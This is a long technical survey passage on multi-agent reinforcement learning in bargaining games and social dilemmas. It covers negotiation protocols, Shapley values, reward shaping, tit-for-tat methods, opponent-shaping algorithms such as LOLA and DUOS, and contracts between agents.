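| Book | (4, 9) | 13 | 36 | 4 |
| Nothing | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The split worth (10, 6) has the highest sum and the highest product. The split worth (8, 7) has the highest minimum and is the closest of the five to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, since each player could have hoped for 10. Moving one ball from A to B turns the first split into the second, so A loses 2 and B gains 1. A researcher therefore has to pick a welfare function before calling either split the better deal. If A takes only the three balls, the result is (6, 7), which is worse for A than (8, 7) and no better for B, so the agents have missed an improvement whatever welfare function they favour.

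Neither player knows the other's values, so neither can look up this table. A doesn't value hats, so it can infer that B does. But if values are whole numbers, nine sets of values for B are still possible. For example, B might value the book at 8, each hat at 1 and the balls at 0, so that an offer of both hats would be worth 2 to B instead of 6. An agent can learn about its partner from the partner's proposals, but the partner may have reason to hide what it wants.

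Li and colleagues, who also had people negotiate with their agents, measured how much an agent gains from guessing its opponent's values accurately. They trained agents against fixed opponents, using a search that sampled possible values for the opponent before each move. With enough data, a search that learned to guess these values did about as well as one given the true values. Against the strongest opponent, a deep Q-network without search did worse than even a search that guessed at random, and it was still behind after 20,000 episodes of training. A poor deal in this game may therefore result from poor inference or planning, so it is weak evidence by itself of how willing an agent is to compromise.

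### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

Cao and colleagues used a similar game with peppers, cherries and strawberries to test whether agents could learn to communicate while bargaining. A *selfish* agent was rewarded only for its own items, while a *prosocial* agent was rewarded for the total value that both agents received. In different games, each agent saw its partner's proposals, messages from its partner made of symbols with no fixed meaning, both, or neither. An agent could accept a proposal it could not see, and the proposal still took effect.

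The table below gives the total value the agents obtained, as a fraction of the most they could have obtained together. The ranges cover the middle half of the results from 20 seeds, with 128 games per seed.

| What agents could see | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 0.81–0.95 | 0.89–1.0 |
| Symbols | 0.61–0.94 | 1.0–1.0 |
| Both | 0.81–0.95 | 0.88–1.0 |
| Neither | 0.62–0.97 | 0.93–1.0 |

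Selfish agents that saw proposals learned to keep what they valued and give up the rest. Each got more than half of the value it would have got from the whole pool, and their shares were roughly equal. They also settled for less than they had first asked for. Cao and colleagues call this fair negotiation. The random time limit probably contributed, since a fixed limit had favoured the first mover.

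The symbols didn't help selfish agents, which averaged 0.75 of the maximum with symbols and 0.77 with no communication. In the games with symbols, one agent took all the items, and which agent did so varied at random. A theoretical explanation is that the symbols were *cheap talk*, meaning that sending one doesn't directly change the sender's reward or commit the sender to anything, and the receiver can't check whether it is true. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) mentions similar failures in sequential social dilemmas. Cao and colleagues suspected that selfish agents might do better in repeated games, where a liar could be punished later.

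Prosocial agents did use the symbols, and averaged 0.99. Without communicating, they averaged 0.95. They can score well with a simple rule, such as letting one agent take everything it values at all. When they saw only proposals they averaged 0.93, which is lower than their score without communication and so does not show that they negotiated successfully.

### Choosing partners as well as terms

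With more than two players, agents may also have to choose whom to make a deal with. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) studied this choice in weighted voting games. Each of five agents has a weight, and a team needs a total weight of at least 15, the *quota*. The first team to form and agree on how to split a fixed reward receives it, and the other agents get nothing.

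An agent's bargaining power depends on which teams need it, and this can differ a lot from its weight. The *Shapley value* is one way to measure this. Imagine that the agents join a team one at a time in random order. The agent that brings the team up to the quota is *pivotal*, and an agent's Shapley value is the proportion of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. For weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the values are:

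| Weight | Share of total weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 7% |
| 6 | 17% | 15% |
| 7 | 20% | 23% |
| 8 | 23% | 23% |
| 9 | 26% | 32% |

Any three of these agents reach the quota, as do the pairs with weights 6 and 9, 7 and 8, 7 and 9, and 8 and 9. The weakest agent is in none of these pairs, so it is pivotal only as the third to join. The agents with weights 7 and 8 are equally useful to potential partners despite their different weights.

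Bachrach and colleagues combined this game with two protocols. In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a split of the reward, and everyone on the team has to accept. If anyone refuses, the game either continues with a new random proposer or ends with nothing for anyone. In Team Patches, agents walk around a grid, gather on coloured patches and state how much of the reward they demand. The agents on a patch make a deal when they together reach the quota and their demands add up to no more than the reward. If there is no deal after 100 steps, everyone gets zero.

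Under both protocols, the agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values. The main exception was in games with very unequal power, where strong agents got more than weak ones but less than their Shapley value. To test whether the agents had failed to work out who was strong, the researchers told them everyone's Shapley values, and the same deviation appeared. This leaves the protocol and the learning process as possible causes.

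Including games in which all agents have equal power made the fit even closer. Those games are weaker evidence for the prediction, because agents that had learned nothing about power and split rewards evenly over time would also match the Shapley value. Games with unequal power are a better test, and the prediction was least accurate in them.

The Shapley value also does not depend on the protocol. For Propose-Accept with a known number of rounds, Bachrach and colleagues calculated an equilibrium by working backwards from the last round, as in the alternating-offers game. The equilibrium shares change with the number of rounds. In one example, two agents have weights of 0.4, three have weights of 0.2 and the quota is 1. Each strong agent has a Shapley value of 0.3 and each weak one 0.133, while the equilibrium shares with ten rounds are 0.315 and 0.124.

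An experiment in Team Patches showed that the setting can affect how agents divide the reward, even when the weights, the quota and the Shapley values stay the same. As the researchers moved the starting position of the agent with the highest weight further from the nearest patch, its share dropped significantly, because the others had more time to form a team before it arrived.

### Bargaining on a grid

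Colored Trails is a family of negotiation games played on a board of coloured tiles. Players hold coloured chips and want to reach a flag, and to move to a neighbouring tile they must give up a chip of that tile's colour. In the three-player version that Li and colleagues used, two proposers each offer a trade to a responder, which accepts one offer or neither. Everyone then moves as close to the flag as their chips allow. A player's score is 10 points for each chip it has left minus 25 for each step it is from the flag, and its payoff is the improvement over its starting score.

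The disagreement point varies with the chips that players are dealt, whereas in Deal or No Deal it is always zero. If a player is three steps from the flag and holds four chips, two of which match the second and third tiles on its path, it can't take the first step and scores −75 + 40 = −35. If it swaps one of its useless chips for one that matches the first tile, it can reach the flag with one chip left and score 10, so the trade is worth 45 points to it. Another player might already hold all the chips it needs and reach the same score without trading.

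Two proposers compete for one responder, and each makes a single offer, as in the ultimatum game. The proposers see the responder's chips but not each other's, so neither knows how good the other's offer will be. If both have something the responder wants, competition should push them towards more generous offers.

Li and colleagues used Colored Trails to compare training methods. Their agents built a pool of policies by repeatedly training a best response to a mixture of the policies already in the pool. The researchers varied the rule for choosing the mixture and measured how far the outcomes were from the Pareto frontier. A rule that maximised the Nash product came closest, beating the next best by 3 points, and five of the six best rules were based on the Nash solution. The game and protocol stayed the same, so the difference came from training. The distance to the frontier does not show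 who gained, because an outcome on the frontier can be very good for one player and poor for another.

Agents make no explicit offers in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, which Stastny and colleagues created to study normative disagreement. A red and a blue agent move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. They can collect the *cooperation coin* only by stepping onto it together, and it benefits one agent more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the *disagreement coin*. The agents earn the highest total by always taking the cooperation coin. To make the outcome more equal, the agent that benefits less must sometimes be allowed to take a disagreement coin.

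In a made-up example, the cooperation coin gives red a reward of 3 and blue a reward of 1, while a disagreement coin gives blue 2. If the agents always cooperate, they receive (3, 1) per turn. If blue takes its own coin half the time, they receive (1.5, 1.5), which makes their rewards equal but lowers the total by a quarter.

The agents don't tell each other which arrangement they have in mind, so each has to infer it from the other's moves. The blue agent might take its own coin because it is defecting or because it considers the cooperation coin unfair to it. Stastny and colleagues found that agents using a version of tit-for-tat sometimes punished such moves as defection when the other agent was pursuing a different impartial welfare function.

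### Prices that nobody sets

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied terms of trade in a larger group. In their game, Fruit Market, agents with different abilities and tastes grow fruit, eat it and exchange it with others nearby. There is no money, so the price of a banana is the number of apples someone gives for it. The researchers trained 16 agents, each learning only from its own experience, and ten of them took part in each episode.

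Learning to trade at all was difficult because once an agent discovers that eating fruit brings a reward, it tends to eat everything it has and has nothing left to offer. An older learning algorithm mostly ended up with the worst possible reward in this game, but the more recent one that Johanson and colleagues mainly used did learn to trade.

To find out what determined the prices, the researchers changed one condition at a time, such as how common apples were, and trained a new population from scratch for each setting. Economists call this *comparative statics*. If apples become more plentiful, for instance, supply and demand theory predicts that agents will produce more of them and their price will fall. Production, consumption and prices mostly moved in the directions the theory predicts.

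In some versions, different fruits were abundant in different parts of the map, and local prices came to reflect this. Some agents then became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. This became profitable only after other agents had learned to trade and prices had diverged.

### Protocol, training or convention

Suppose two trained agents always agree on (8, 7) in the Deal or No Deal example. They may do so because the protocol gives them similar bargaining power, or because their training rewards equal outcomes. Or they may have happened to settle on this split while learning together, in which case it is a *convention* and another pair might have settled on (10, 6). The agreed split alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

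To test whether the protocol explains an outcome, a researcher can keep the learning rule fixed, change the rules of negotiation and retrain. In alternating offers, adding a single round is an especially strong test because it can greatly change the predicted split. At a discount factor of d = 0.9, theory predicts that the first proposer's share will fall from 0.91 to 0.18 when the game goes from three rounds to four. If agents still split equally after retraining, their bargaining position probably doesn't explain the split. Having each agent play both roles also helps show whether an advantage stays with the role, and so comes from the protocol, or stays with the agent, and so comes from what it learned.

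To test the effect of training, researchers can keep the game fixed and vary the reward or the learning rule, as Cao and colleagues did with selfish and prosocial agents. It is best to change only one at a time, because either can produce a different split. A new reward may change which outcomes an agent pursues, while a new learning rule may change how well it negotiates.

Conventions show up when researchers repeat the same training with different seeds. In their 2021 draft, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues used LOLA, the opponent-shaping method, to train 40 pairs of agents on a repeated version of the asymmetric concert game. Nearly all the pairs reached efficient outcomes, but their payoffs fell into three groups, at roughly (4, 1), (3, 1.5) and (2, 2). Some pairs always went to Bach, some always to Stravinsky and some alternated. The average payoff over all pairs, (2.69, 1.34), does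 not show these differences. When agents from different pairs played each other, they often failed to coordinate.

The three groups also reflect the agents' short memory. Each agent could remember only the previous round, so a pair could repeat one concert or alternate between the two, but it couldn't learn a longer cycle, such as two Bach concerts for every Stravinsky. The seed determined which of the possible conventions a pair adopted.

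## Learning rules under comparison

Researchers study the effect of a learning rule by keeping the game fixed and changing how the agents learn. The usual baseline is *independent learning*, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own reward. Alternative methods change the reward, build in a threat, account for the co-player's learning, or select each agent's training partners.

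### Why naive learners end up defecting

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. If an agent cooperates with probability x and its co-player with probability y, the agent's expected return is −2 − x + 2y per round. Cooperating therefore lowers its own return by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2. At each update, a naive learner treats y as fixed and changes x slightly to raise its own return, which always means lowering x. The co-player does the same with y, so both end up defecting and receiving −2 per round.

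Repeating the game can, in principle, make cooperation worthwhile. If the co-player cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and q after it defects, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point now but gains 2γ(p − q) points in the next round. At γ = 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues used, cooperating is worthwhile if p exceeds q by more than 0.52. Two randomly initialised agents rarely respond to each other that strongly at first, and naive learning does little to make them more responsive, because reciprocating benefits an agent by changing what the co-player learns, and a naive learner's update leaves out that effect.

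Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a memory of one round, so a policy consists of five cooperation probabilities, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round with a standard deviation of 0.14. One cooperating pair and 49 defecting pairs would produce the same figures.

### Changing the reward

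The most direct remedy is to give each agent some stake in the others' results. Write rᵢ for agent i's own reward, N for the number of agents and r′ᵢ for the reward it learns from. Three common versions are:

- *Reward exchange.* Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(N − 1) × Σⱼ rⱼ, where the sum runs over the other agents.
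- *Inequity aversion.* An agent pays a penalty for unequal rewards, so r′ᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0). The α term penalises earning less than others (*disadvantageous* inequity) and the β term penalises earning more (*advantageous* inequity). In gridworlds, where agents collect rewards at different moments, the comparison uses smoothed recent rewards.
- *Social value orientation.* The designer picks a target angle θ* and sets r′ᵢ = rᵢ − w·|θ* − θ|, where θ is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. A target of 45° favours equal rewards and a target of 90° favours the others.

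These rules change the prisoner's dilemma in different ways. With the earlier payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects, an agent should cooperate in a single round under these conditions (angles in radians):

| Changed reward | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reward exchange | if it gives away more than ¼ | if both give away more than ¼ |
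| Inequity aversion | if β > ¼ | never |
| Orientation of 45° | if w > 1.27 | never |
| Orientation of 90° | if w > 1.27 | if w > 1.27 |

If both agents exchange rewards at the same rate, as the first row assumes, exchange can remove the dilemma entirely. Inequity aversion removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator but leaves the fear of being the only one to cooperate. The game then becomes a kind of Stag Hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

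The gridworld results partly fit this picture. Hughes and colleagues found in 2018 that aversion to earning more than others worked only if enough agents in the group had it, while aversion to earning less worked with only a few such agents, because they punished defection immediately. Aversion to earning more was more effective in public goods games such as Cleanup, where two agents in a group of five did most of the cleaning. Aversion to earning less was more effective in commons games. Delaying the penalty for earning more eliminated its benefit. This suggests that the penalty both changes an agent's incentives and eases credit assignment, by giving the agent prompt feedback on which of its actions hurt the others.

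### Building in a threat

Tit-for-tat needs some way to recognise a defection, which is difficult when cooperating consists of a long series of moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, measured defection by what the partner gains from it. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), has three steps:

1. *Train two policies.* Agents that train together on the sum of both rewards produce a cooperative policy. Agents that train on their own rewards produce a punishment policy.
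2. *Keep an account.* The agent starts with the cooperative policy. When its partner makes a move other than the one that policy prescribes, the agent simulates the game from that point many times. Half the simulations start with the partner's actual move and half with the prescribed one, and in all of them both players cooperate afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is the *debit*.
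3. *Punish, then forgive.* Once the accumulated debits pass a threshold, the agent switches to the punishment policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, with α above 1, and then returns to cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a partner that exploits a cooperator gains 1 point, and it loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection compared with mutual cooperation. One round of punishment is therefore enough when α = 1.5, but two are needed when α = 3. A higher α deters exploitation more strongly but makes mistaken punishments more harmful.

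Lerer and Peysakhovich compared the method with fixed policies in the Coin Game, playing each pairing 1,000 times. They also tested *Grim*, which defects permanently once the partner departs from the prescribed move. The middle column below shows how much worse a policy does against a defector than a defector would. The last column shows how much its partner gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting.

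| Policy | Points against itself | Exposure to a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT made cooperation worthwhile for the partner. Grim behaved almost exactly like permanent defection because it treats any unexpected move as a betrayal. With amTFT, a partner that takes a different but equally good route to its own coin accumulates no debit on average. The same ranking appeared in a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2, so both players do best by never scoring.

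In the Coin Game, a new selfish learner also trained against each fixed policy. It learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator and to grab all coins against the defector, but it learned to cooperate with amTFT. This is a stronger test than the table because the learner could adapt to exploit weaknesses in each policy. The test could not be repeated in Pong, where the learning algorithm was unstable.

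The threat works only if the players have already settled how to share the gains. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that all cooperative policies give the same split, and acknowledge that otherwise the players face a further coordination problem. A designer could train the cooperative policy on a welfare function other than the sum of payoffs, but two agents with different welfare functions might then count each other's attempts at fairness as defection. Stastny and colleagues observed this kind of mistaken punishment in their bargaining games.

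amTFT gets its two policies before it meets its partner. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, instead had agents learn to reciprocate during play. Their reciprocating agents made outcomes better for the group when they learned alongside selfish agents, in a two-player game and in dilemmas with five players.

### Shaping what the co-player learns

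Foerster and colleagues' LOLA keeps each agent's reward selfish and changes the update instead. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the expected returns. A naive learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the co-player's next learning step. It assumes that the co-player is naive, so Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂ and η is the co-player's step size. An approximation for small steps gives this update, with δ as the agent's own step size:

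Δθ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is naive learning. The second combines how much the agent would gain from a change in the co-player's policy with how the agent's own policy changes the direction of the co-player's learning. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that the method therefore depends on treating the co-player's update, Δθ₂, as a function of the agent's parameters, θ₁.

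A simplified example shows how this can produce tit-for-tat. In the game with payoffs from 0 to −3, the agent cooperates with probability p after the co-player cooperates and with probability q after the co-player defects. The co-player cooperates with probability y in every round. All three probabilities start at ½, and there is no discounting.

- *Naive learning.* Raising p costs the agent ½ point per unit, because the situation comes up half the time and cooperating costs 1. The same is true of q, so both fall and the agent drifts towards always defecting.
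- *LOLA.* The co-player's incentive to raise y is −1 + 2(p − q). Raising p makes this incentive larger and raising q makes it smaller. The co-player's cooperation is worth 2 points to the agent, so the second term adds 4η to the gradient for p and subtracts 4η from the gradient for q. With η = ¼, the gradients are +½ for p and −1½ for q.

The agent learns to cooperate more with cooperators and less with defectors. Once p exceeds q by more than ½, selfish learning leads the co-player to cooperate. If neither agent could react to the past, the second term would be zero and LOLA would defect like a naive learner.

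In the 2017 experiments with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while naive pairs averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

Foerster and colleagues also paired the two rules with each other. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raised an agent's average from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA learner, so each player had a selfish reason to adopt LOLA. A more elaborate version, which assumes its opponent uses LOLA, did worse against LOLA than the standard version did. These comparisons cover only gradient-based rules, and the researchers left open whether a broader search could find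 a way to exploit LOLA.

When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher et al., 2018) gives an example in which this hurts both. Two riders on a tandem face opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. Their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, so each wants the bicycle to balance but finds it easier to pedal forwards. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1. If both use full LOLA gradients with a step size of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, because each pedals harder, expecting the other to ease off. If the riders pedal equally hard, each has a loss of 0.44, compared with 0 for naive learners.

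Letcher and colleagues traced the problem to the shaping term. Removing it gives a method called LookAhead, which predicts the co-player's next step without trying to influence it. They proved that LookAhead converges locally to stable equilibria, but it mostly defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their method, Stable Opponent Shaping, reduces the shaping term near an equilibrium and when the term conflicts with LookAhead. It keeps the convergence guarantee, and it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. *COLA* (2022) addresses the mistaken assumption by looking for update rules that remain consistent when both players shape each other.

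### Looking further ahead with less information

LOLA accounts for a single learning step. In 2022, Lu and colleagues introduced model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which treats a long series of matches as one larger game where each move is to choose a policy for the next match. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then find a sequence of policies that earns a high return while the co-player learns, without calculating the co-player's gradients. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues report the original result against a naive learner, in which M-FOS earned −0.51 per round and its opponent earned −2.14. Mutual cooperation pays −1, so M-FOS had learned to exploit the other player.

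Other methods model how the co-player chooses actions. LOQA (2024) assumes that the co-player picks action b in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q₂(s, b)), where Q₂(s, b) is the co-player's expected return after that action. This return depends on the agent's policy, so the agent can work out how changing its policy would shift the co-player's choices.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a change in one quantity. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turns out than the agent's average prospects in that state. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes actions with a positive advantage A₁ more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ with

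A* = A₁ + βγ·H·A₂

where H is the discounted sum of the agent's own advantages so far, A₂ is the co-player's current advantage and β sets the strength of shaping. Suppose an action costs the agent 1 and benefits the co-player by 2, and βγ = ½. If the interaction has gone well for the agent, with H = 2, then A* = −1 + 2 = 1 and the agent learns to do the favour more often. If H = −2, then A* = −3 and it learns to withhold it.

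Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA contains a similar product of advantages, as does LOLA under a technical condition. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments with ten seeds, Advantage Alignment learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, its agents cooperated with each other and resisted permanent defectors about as well as LOQA agents did. Lee and colleagues later failed to reproduce the prisoner's dilemma result for Advantage Alignment and reproduced LOQA's on only one of three seeds, so these results need independent confirmation.

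A separate line of work puts the shaping into the agent's memory. Lee and colleagues place SHAPER (2024), learning-aware policy gradients (COALA-PG, 2025) and in-context co-player inference (2026) in this group. The agents in these methods are recurrent networks or sequence models that choose actions from their own history of play. They can adjust to a co-player by updating their memory while their parameters stay fixed. According to Lee and colleagues, the drawback is that the learning procedure is hidden inside a network that researchers must retrain for each game.

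DUOS (2026) uses one network for the agent's policy and a separate network that updates that policy after each match, using the agent's experience. Researchers train the second network in advance, over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, to maximise the agent's lifetime return. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS eventually cooperated in 16.4% of rounds, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9%. To check whether DUOS was shaping the other agent's learning, the researchers replayed each lifetime with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time, not just on the final policy.

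Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, even though the rule exploits naive learners. The method did not work well in the Coin Game, where a different version of the rule learned to make almost the same updates as an ordinary policy-gradient learner. This version can only rescale ordinary updates, and the designers suspect that it was too restricted to shape an opponent.

### Choosing the training partners

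An agent that trains with one partner may learn habits that suit only that partner. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) build up a pool of policies instead:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Simulate the combinations of policies in the pool and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use a *meta-strategy solver* to choose a mixture of the policies in the table.
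4. Train a best response for each player against co-players drawn from this mixture, add it to the pool and repeat.

The co-players stay fixed during each round of training, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The solver strongly influences the result because it determines which behaviour the next policy must respond to.

Li and colleagues used the Nash bargaining solution as a solver, choosing the mixture with the highest Nash product. Their algorithm maximises the sum of log(uᵢ − dᵢ), where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and dᵢ its disagreement payoff. Maximising this sum gives the same solution as maximising the Nash product, but is easier because the logarithm makes the problem concave. The algorithm repeatedly takes a step in a direction that increases the sum, then moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

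This solver brought agents closest to the Pareto frontier in Colored Trails, the chip-trading game. The game has so few possible moves that Li and colleagues could train the best responses with deep Q-networks and no search, which helped them isolate the effect of the solver.

This procedure uses the Nash product to select training partners, but each best response still maximises its own player's reward. In the asymmetric concert game, with agreements worth (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, the Nash solution is a coin toss between the concerts. If each player trains against a partner that attends each concert half the time, without seeing the coin, the first player earns an average of 2 from choosing Bach and 1 from choosing Stravinsky, while the second earns 0.5 from Bach and 1 from Stravinsky. They therefore learn to go to different concerts and would get nothing when paired. Training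 with good partners makes an efficient deal more likely but does not bind the players to it.

For Deal or No Deal, Li and colleagues trained more than 100 agents and also varied what the tree search maximised. The agents they selected as the most cooperative and the fairest both searched for a high Nash product, but neither used the Nash solver to choose its training partners. In games without human players, these two agents reached Nash products of 44.5 and 42.6, compared with 23.5 for a deep Q-network trained in self-play. The two agents differ from the Q-network in their training partners, use of search and objective, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

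Lee and colleagues used a similar procedure to make DUOS more robust. They repeatedly trained opponents to exploit the current rule and added them to its training population. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, this reduced the rule's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

### What each rule needs to know

The rules differ greatly in the information they use about a co-player:

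| Learning rule | Information used while playing or learning with a co-player | Preparation beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning from samples | own observations and rewards | none |
| Changed rewards | the other agents' rewards | none |
| amTFT | the co-player's actions and reward function, and a simulator | cooperative and punishment policies |
| LOLA | the co-player's parameters, rewards and assumed learning rule | none |
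| LOLA with opponent modelling | the co-player's actions, rewards and assumed learning rule | none |
| M-FOS | both policies in matrix games; the state and both rewards in the Coin Game | training against learners |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | the co-player's actions and rewards, to estimate its values | none |
| SHAPER, COALA-PG, in-context inference | own history | training with other agents |
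| DUOS | own history and payoffs | training with known opponents |
| PSRO with the Nash solver | own observations, for a finished policy | a simulator and every player's payoffs |

Independent learning also requires the co-player's policy if researchers calculate its gradients exactly, as they often do in matrix games. "Naive learning" can therefore refer to an algorithm that uses the co-player's policy or to one that doesn't.

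Comparing rules without regard to this column can credit a learning rule with an advantage that comes from its data. For example, when Foerster and colleagues withheld the co-player's parameters and had each LOLA agent estimate them from observed actions, the share of own-colour coins in the Coin Game fell from about 80% to about 60%. The game and the basic rule were the same. Comparing only the first version with independent learners would not have shown how much the extra information contributed.

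In bargaining, giving a learning rule access to a co-player's rewards can change the game itself. Much of the difficulty in Deal or No Deal, for example, is inferring the other side's private values, and a rule that uses the co-player's rewards during learning makes this easier. When Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a negotiation game, they made the item values public so that the independent learners they compared it with would have the same information. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result then applies to bargaining with known rather than private values.

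Practice is another hidden advantage. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament, the Reciprocator method could play 2,048 unscored practice matches against its opponent before each update. DUOS had no such practice but had been trained extensively beforehand. No single budget makes such methods equal, so researchers should report both kinds of preparation and, where possible, test each rule with and without its privileged information.

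### Cooperation under a changed reward

Even with equal information, experiments with a rule that changes the reward test something different from experiments with a rule that leaves agents selfish. Suppose two agents exchange 30% of their rewards in the prisoner's dilemma. Exploiting a cooperator now earns 2.8 instead of 4, so both agents prefer mutual cooperation, which earns 3. The experiment shows that a designer who controls both agents can give them goals that make cooperation easy, but it doesn't show whether agents with the original goals could sustain cooperation.

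This difference matters in practice when a designer controls only one agent. If a changed reward makes that agent cooperate unconditionally while its partner remains selfish, the agent gets 0 under the original payoffs and the partner gets 4. Testing this pairing and scoring it with the original rewards reveals the problem, which a test where every agent has the changed reward would miss. By contrast, LOLA's gains against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma show that a selfish player can benefit from adopting it alone.

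amTFT combines the two approaches, since it uses the summed reward to learn what cooperation looks like and a threat to make cooperation pay for a selfish partner. Its evaluation therefore has to include selfish partners, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's did. Rules that leave the reward selfish need mixed pairings too, because M-FOS and DUOS both learned to earn more than the cooperative payoff at a naive learner's expense.

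## Communication, contracts and reputation as experimental treatments

A researcher can keep the agents' learning rule fixed and add an institution to the game, such as a message channel, a system of contracts or a record of past behaviour. The control condition uses the same learners without the institution. To interpret a difference between the two conditions, the researcher needs to know which new actions or observations the institution gives the agents and which promises the environment enforces.

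### Messages that bind nobody

The simplest treatment lets each agent send a symbol that the others can see, as an extra action, but enforces nothing. Such cheap talk should not help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because defecting still earns more whatever the players have promised. For example, defecting might earn an agent 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left cheap talk out of its comparison of institutions for this reason. It also left out third parties that only recommend actions.

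Messages are more likely to help when the players mainly need to coordinate. In the concert game, a player who announces "Bach" and expects to be believed does best by going to Bach, so the announcement is credible. The players can still disagree about whose announcement to follow. In negotiation, where a sender may gain by misleading its partner, Cao and colleagues' selfish agents did no better when exchanging symbols than without communication.

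### Contracts that transfer reward

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) added a stage before the game in which one agent proposes a contract and the agents then accept or reject it. The contract is a rule that moves reward between agents depending on the state and their actions, with transfers that always sum to zero. It changes the agents' rewards but doesn't restrict their actions. If everyone accepts, the environment makes the transfers automatically; otherwise, the agents play the original game.

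In the prisoner's dilemma above, let the contract fine each defector an amount f, payable to the other player. A player then earns:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | f |
| Defect | 5 − f | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5 − f, so cooperation is the better choice if the fine f exceeds 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns f and defecting earns 1, because two defectors' fines cancel out, so a fine above 1 is enough. A fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice in both cases. A fine of 1.5 removes the fear of being exploited but not the greed, since exploiting a cooperator still earns 3.5 rather than 3, so the game becomes a version of Chicken.

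With a fine of 2.5, both players have a reason to sign, because each can expect 3 with the contract and 1 without it. But suppose the proposer also charges a fee for signing. The other player gains 2 from the contract, so it should accept any fee below 2. A fee just under 2 leaves the proposer with almost 5 and the other player with little more than 1. Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for fully observed Markov games in which a single agent may propose any of a sufficiently rich set of contracts. In every equilibrium without empty threats, the total return is as high as possible and the proposer keeps the entire gain. The contract removes the social dilemma, but the proposal stage becomes an ultimatum game. If several agents may propose, efficiency is no longer guaranteed.

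Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four or eight agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They fixed the form of each contract and let the agents settle one number. In Cleanup, it was a payment of up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste an agent removed, funded jointly by the other agents. In Harvest, it was a fine of up to 10 points for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. They compared the contracting agents both with selfish agents in the unmodified game and with a central controller trained to maximise the total reward.

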